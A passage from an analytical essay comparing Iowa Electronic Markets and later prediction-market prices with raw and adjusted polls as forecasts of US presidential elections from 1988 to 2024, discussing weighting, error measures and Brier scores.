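Pooling the polls also gives some elections much more influence than others. The 2004 campaign accounts for 368 of the 964 polls, six times as many as 1988, and for more than half of all the polls taken over 100 days before an election. The next table shows Berg and colleagues' win rates by year and Erikson and Wlezien's average errors.

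| Election | Polls | Win rate, whole campaign | Win rate, more than 100 days | IEM error, last 200 days | Poll error, last 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 59 | 58% | 93% | 3.93 | 5.55 |
| 1992 | 151 | 72% | 71% | 5.68 | 7.06 |
| 1996 | 157 | 87% | 91% | 1.01 | 5.32 |
| 2000 | 229 | 76% | 96% | 0.84 | 3.08 |
| 2004 | 368 | 70% | 66% | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| Elections weighted equally | – | 72% | 83% | 2.47 | 4.51 |

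Giving each election the same weight lowers the market's overall win rate against the polls only slightly, from 74 to 72 percent. But it raises the win rate more than 100 days before the election from 74 to 83 percent, because 2004 was the market's weakest year that far out. Raw polls were unusually close to the result in 2004, so the market had less room to improve on them.

The 2004 market also covered a longer period than the others. It opened in February 2003, 17 months before the Democrats nominated Kerry, while the other four opened in the election year or a few days before it. "More than 100 days" can therefore mean up to 20 months before the election in 2004, but only about five in 1988.

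Equal weighting partly restores support for the idea that the market does relatively better at long range, because the earliest forecasts now have the best record. The win rates become 83 percent more than 100 days before the election, 78 percent at 66 to 100 days, 61 percent at 32 to 65, 71 percent at 6 to 31, and 75 percent in the last five days. There is still no steady trend, and the low point in the middle is due in large part to the 13 polls from 1988.

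The market's average error depends more heavily on how the elections are weighted. Berg and colleagues report 1.82 points, but counting the five elections equally in Erikson and Wlezien's data gives 2.47. Weighting Erikson and Wlezien's yearly errors by the number of polls Berg and colleagues had for each year gives 1.83. The low average therefore comes largely from 1996, 2000 and 2004, which supplied 78 percent of the polls. In 1988 and 1992 the market still beat the raw polls, but it missed the vote share by an average of about four and six points, respectively.

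## Whether the market beats forecasts made from polls

IEM prices were usually closer to the result than raw polls from 1988 to 2004, but a raw poll isn't meant to forecast the result. Erikson and Wlezien give the example of an incumbent who leads 60 to 40 in a May poll while market prices imply a 55 percent vote share. The market will probably come closer, because large early leads usually shrink. But anyone who allows for this can get a better forecast from the same poll. Erikson and Wlezien therefore compared IEM prices with polls adjusted in this way.

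### Turning a poll into a forecast

Erikson and Wlezien made their poll projections with a straight line fitted to earlier elections:

V = a + bP

P is the share of the two-party vote that the latest poll gives the president's party, minus 50. V is that party's projected share on election day, also minus 50. The slope b is the fraction of a poll lead that usually remains on election day. Polls tend to understate support for the president's party, especially in the summer, and the constant a corrects for this. If polls needed no correction, a would be 0 and b would be 1.

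They fitted a separate line for each of the last 200 days of the campaign. Over those 200 days, the slope rose from below 0.4 to about 0.8. Each projection used only earlier elections, so a forecaster at the time could have made the same calculation. The projections for 1988, for example, used polls from 1952 to 1984.

For an incumbent leading 60 to 40, P is 10. With a slope of 0.4 and a constant of zero, V is 4, and the projected share is 54 percent. On the eve of the election, when the slope is 0.8, the same lead gives a projected share of 58 percent.

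The constant matters most when the challenger is ahead. Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, describes a similar line for early-September polls. Its slope is 0.55, and an incumbent party polling at 47 percent can expect 50 percent of the vote, so the constant is 0.55 × 3, or 1.65. An incumbent who leads by 20 points in early September can expect to win by about 14, but a challenger with the same lead can expect to win by only about 8.

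### Prices against projections, 1988 to 2004

Over the last 200 days of the five campaigns, IEM prices missed the vote share by an average of 2.41 points, and the latest raw polls missed it by 4.46. Erikson and Wlezien's projections from the polls missed by an average of 2.13 points and were closer than the price on 55 percent of days.

| Election | IEM error (points) | Daily projection error (points) | Days the IEM was closer |
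|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.93 | 2.86 | 28% |
| 1992 | 5.68 | 4.21 | 25% |
| 1996 | 1.01 | 1.76 | 64% |
| 2000 | 0.84 | 1.16 | 62% |
| 2004 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 41% |
| All days | 2.41 | 2.13 | 45% |

The market's larger error comes entirely from 1988 and 1992, when it missed by 4.9 points on average and the projections missed by 3.6. In the next three elections combined, the market missed by 0.9 points and the projections by 1.2. For most of 1992, traders wrongly expected George H. W. Bush to recover. Erikson and Wlezien suggest that some of them were relying on the economist Ray Fair's model. It had an excellent record through 1988, but it forecast 56 percent of the two-party vote for Bush, who received about 46.5 percent.

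A projection from a single day's polls still includes much of their sampling error. Averaging the projections over a week reduced their error to about 1.7 points and made them more accurate than the market on 63 percent of days. The averaged projections also had a smaller average error than the market in every election except 2000. Averaging the market prices over a week as well made almost no difference.

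Erikson and Wlezien put the market's error at 2.41 points, compared with the 1.82 that Berg and colleagues reported. The figures differ because Erikson and Wlezien counted each day once instead of each poll, which gives more weight to 1988 and 1992. Weighting the yearly errors by the number of polls halves the daily projections' advantage over the market, from 0.28 points to 0.14.

Compared with projections made from polls, the market did worst early in the campaign. That is when it should have its greatest advantage, because traders have the most opportunity to anticipate events that polls cannot yet reflect. More than 120 days before the election, the market price was less than a third of the time closer to the result than the daily projection, compared with 64 percent of the time in the last 30 days. The Iowa group's suggestion that the market does relatively better at longer horizons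 is therefore true, at most, of comparisons with raw polls.

These results don't establish that projections are better than IEM prices in general. Erikson and Wlezien calculated a probability below 0.0001 that a trader following their weekly projections would lose money, but the data come from only five elections. The daily projections beat the market in three of the five, and the weekly averages did so in four. If the two methods were equally good, the projections would still win at least four of five elections about 19 percent of the time. The expected profit was only 1.4 percent of the money invested. Although each projection used only earlier data, Erikson and Wlezien chose their method after all five elections were over, whereas traders had to commit money at the time. Still, the method is very simple, and the market's large advantage over raw polls disappeared when they applied it.

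### Correcting the prices too

Erikson and Wlezien corrected the polls but not the prices. They argue that a price is already a forecast, so traders should have made any necessary correction themselves. They also tried correcting each election's prices, using the relationship between price and result in the other four elections. The poll projections were closer to the result than the corrected prices on 64 percent of days and in four of the five elections. When they fitted the poll projections to the other four elections in the same way, the projections were closer on 62 percent of days.

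These checks are weak evidence against the market, because four elections are too few to estimate a line's slope and constant reliably. The correction may have made the prices worse just by adding noise.

### Whether prices add information to the polls

A price can be less accurate than a projection and still contain information that the polls lack. Suppose the projection is 54 percent, the price is 51 cents and the result is 53 percent. The projection is closer, but the price correctly indicated that 54 was too high.

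Erikson and Wlezien tested whether the market beats projections made from polls, using an imaginary bet on whether the vote would be above or below the projection. A gambler who always bet in the direction of the IEM price would have won 58 percent of the time against daily projections. Much of that edge came from the market's resistance to unusual polls. Against the weekly average, the gambler would have won 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

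They also checked whether prices anticipated the polls. If traders saw a change in opinion coming, the polls should have moved toward the market afterward. They did so 50.1 percent of the time over the next week and 46.3 percent over the next two weeks.

### The winner-take-all market

Erikson and Wlezien also tested the IEM's winner-take-all prices. To do this, they had to turn each projected vote share into a probability of winning, which depends on how far off the projection is likely to be. A candidate projected to get 52 percent of the vote has about a 69 percent chance of winning if the projection's standard error is 4 points, and about an 84 percent chance if it is 2 points.

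From 1992 to 2004, these poll-based probabilities were closer to the outcome than the market prices on 87 percent of 656 days, and in 1996 they were closer on 99 percent of days. More than 90 days before an election, the price tended to stay near 50 cents even when the polls pointed to a clear winner. Erikson and Wlezien conclude that traders expected more campaign surprises than occurred, and so paid too much for contracts on candidates like Bob Dole. They compare this with the "longshot bias" at racetracks, where gamblers bet too much on unlikely winners.

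The 87 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because scoring by absolute error rewards exaggeration. Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. A forecast of 70 percent will be off by 0.42 on average, but a forecast of 100 percent will be off by only 0.30. Rothschild makes the same criticism and relies on squared error, under which the 70 percent forecast does better. Four elections are too few to show whether the projections were rightly confident or the favorites happened to win.

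Berg and Rietz (2019), in *Longshots, overconfidence and efficiency on the Iowa Electronic Market*, compared winner-take-all prices with how often the events happened, and did not find the longshot bias seen at racetracks. At intermediate horizons, they saw signs of the opposite problem, overconfidence, which makes favorites too expensive. They also found that information from outside the market could have improved prices at those horizons, which partly supports Erikson and Wlezien's view that traders did not fully use the available information.

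### The case for raw polls

Berg and colleagues knew of the objection when they published their 964-poll comparison, and gave three reasons for using raw polls. First, they wanted their evidence to apply where there is no long record of past surveys from which to build an adjustment. Second, researchers did not agree on which adjustment was best. Third, the media report raw results and the public relies on them. Pollsters have published unadjusted results since a commission that investigated their failure in the 1948 election recommended it.

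A company forecasting sales of a new product has no past polls from which to estimate a and b, so the comparison with raw surveys may be the most useful one for it. That comparison may also be the most useful for a newspaper reader choosing between today's poll and today's price. The Iowa group showed that the price was usually the better choice of the two.

These reasons do not support the claim that traders foresee developments that polls cannot reveal. Presidential elections do have a long polling record, which traders can use. The disagreement over methods is a weaker defense because Erikson and Wlezien matched the market with a simple linear adjustment to the latest poll.

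### Later tests, mostly on other exchanges

Most later studies use data from commercial exchanges, where traders can invest far more than the IEM's $500 limit. These studies provide evidence about election markets in general, and only indirectly about the IEM.

Rothschild studied Intrade, a commercial exchange, during the last 130 days of the 2008 campaign. He compared its prices for 50 state-level presidential races and 24 Senate races with the probabilities published by FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's forecasting site. Intrade's raw prices were slightly less accurate. Rothschild then corrected them for longshot bias, arguing that Erikson and Wlezien should have done the same:

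corrected probability = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The formula moves prices away from 50 cents, so a price of 85 cents becomes a probability of about 95 percent. The price can be lower than the probability because a trader who thinks a candidate has a 95 percent chance may refuse to pay 95 cents when the exchange charges fees and ties up the money for months.

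The corrected prices were more accurate than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, mainly early in the campaign and in uncertain races. They also added information to the poll-based forecasts. Other researchers had estimated the correction from elections through 2004, so Rothschild did not choose it to fit 2008. But all 74 races took place in the same year and shared a national swing toward the Democrats, so they are far from 74 independent tests.

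Arnesen and Bergfjord, in *Prediction markets vs polls*, found that markets beat polls in both 2008 and 2012, and that adjusting the polls, if anything, made them less accurate relative to the markets. Erikson and Wlezien had found the opposite for earlier elections. Arnesen and Bergfjord's summary mentions only "market data", so their finding can't be credited to the IEM in particular. Vaughan Williams and Reade (2014), in *How to Forecast an Election*, used the IEM, Intrade and the betting exchange Betfair, and concluded that markets were more accurate than polls. They compared prices with individual polls as reported, so their result doesn't answer Erikson and Wlezien's objection.

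Few elections have IEM prices, so Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, added older betting markets. They collected election-eve odds for 16 presidential elections between 1936 and 2008. The odds came from New York's Wall Street Curb market, London bookmakers, the IEM for 1992 to 2000, and the commercial exchange Tradesports (later Intrade) for 2004 and 2008. When they predicted the vote from both the odds and the final week's polls, the polls were a strong predictor and the odds added nothing detectable. The same was true for the 12 of these elections held from 1952 onward, when polling was better.

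The comparison used IEM prices for only three of those elections, and by election eve the final polls already contain nearly all the available information, so prices can add little. Bettors could forecast well without polls, however. From 1880 to 1932, before scientific polling, election-eve odds predicted the vote with a typical error of 2.3 points. After polls appeared, the odds largely followed them. In 1948 bettors gave Thomas Dewey, the favorite in the polls, an 89 percent chance of beating Harry Truman, who won.

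### The 2024 election

Commercial markets beat the main poll-based forecasts of the 2024 presidential race. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared them using the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The table gives average daily scores for the last month of the campaign, or the last six days for the House.

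| Forecaster | National | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (market) | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi (market) | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt (market) | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (polls) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist (polls) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (polls) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

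The national comparison depends on one outcome. Polymarket and Kalshi gave Donald Trump an average chance of 57 to 60 percent, while the poll-based models gave him 50 or 51. A steady forecast of 58 percent scores 0.176 if Trump wins and 0.336 if he loses, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way (lower is better). If a slightly different electorate had chosen Kamala Harris, the models would have scored better. The seven battleground states add less evidence than seven independent results would, because Trump won them all. The Senate results were more varied, and there the markets were only slightly more accurate than FiveThirtyEight.

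*Prediction Markets?* analyzed more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign and is less favorable to the large exchanges. On election eve, 93 percent of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78 percent of Kalshi's and 67 percent of Polymarket's. The exchanges also priced identical contracts differently. These percentages cover many obscure contracts as well as the presidential race, and they don't compare the markets with polls.

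Crane and Strumpf did not score the IEM, whose late-September prices had strongly favored a Democratic win in the popular vote. Their results for smaller markets may be more relevant to the IEM. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, did worse in the national race than the exchanges without a cap. Kalshi was less accurate than FiveThirtyEight in the House districts, where its contracts had been open for only six days. Traders spent $236,000 on those contracts, or about $10,000 per district. That per-district figure is similar to the total trading in the IEM's presidential vote-share markets of 1988 and 2000.
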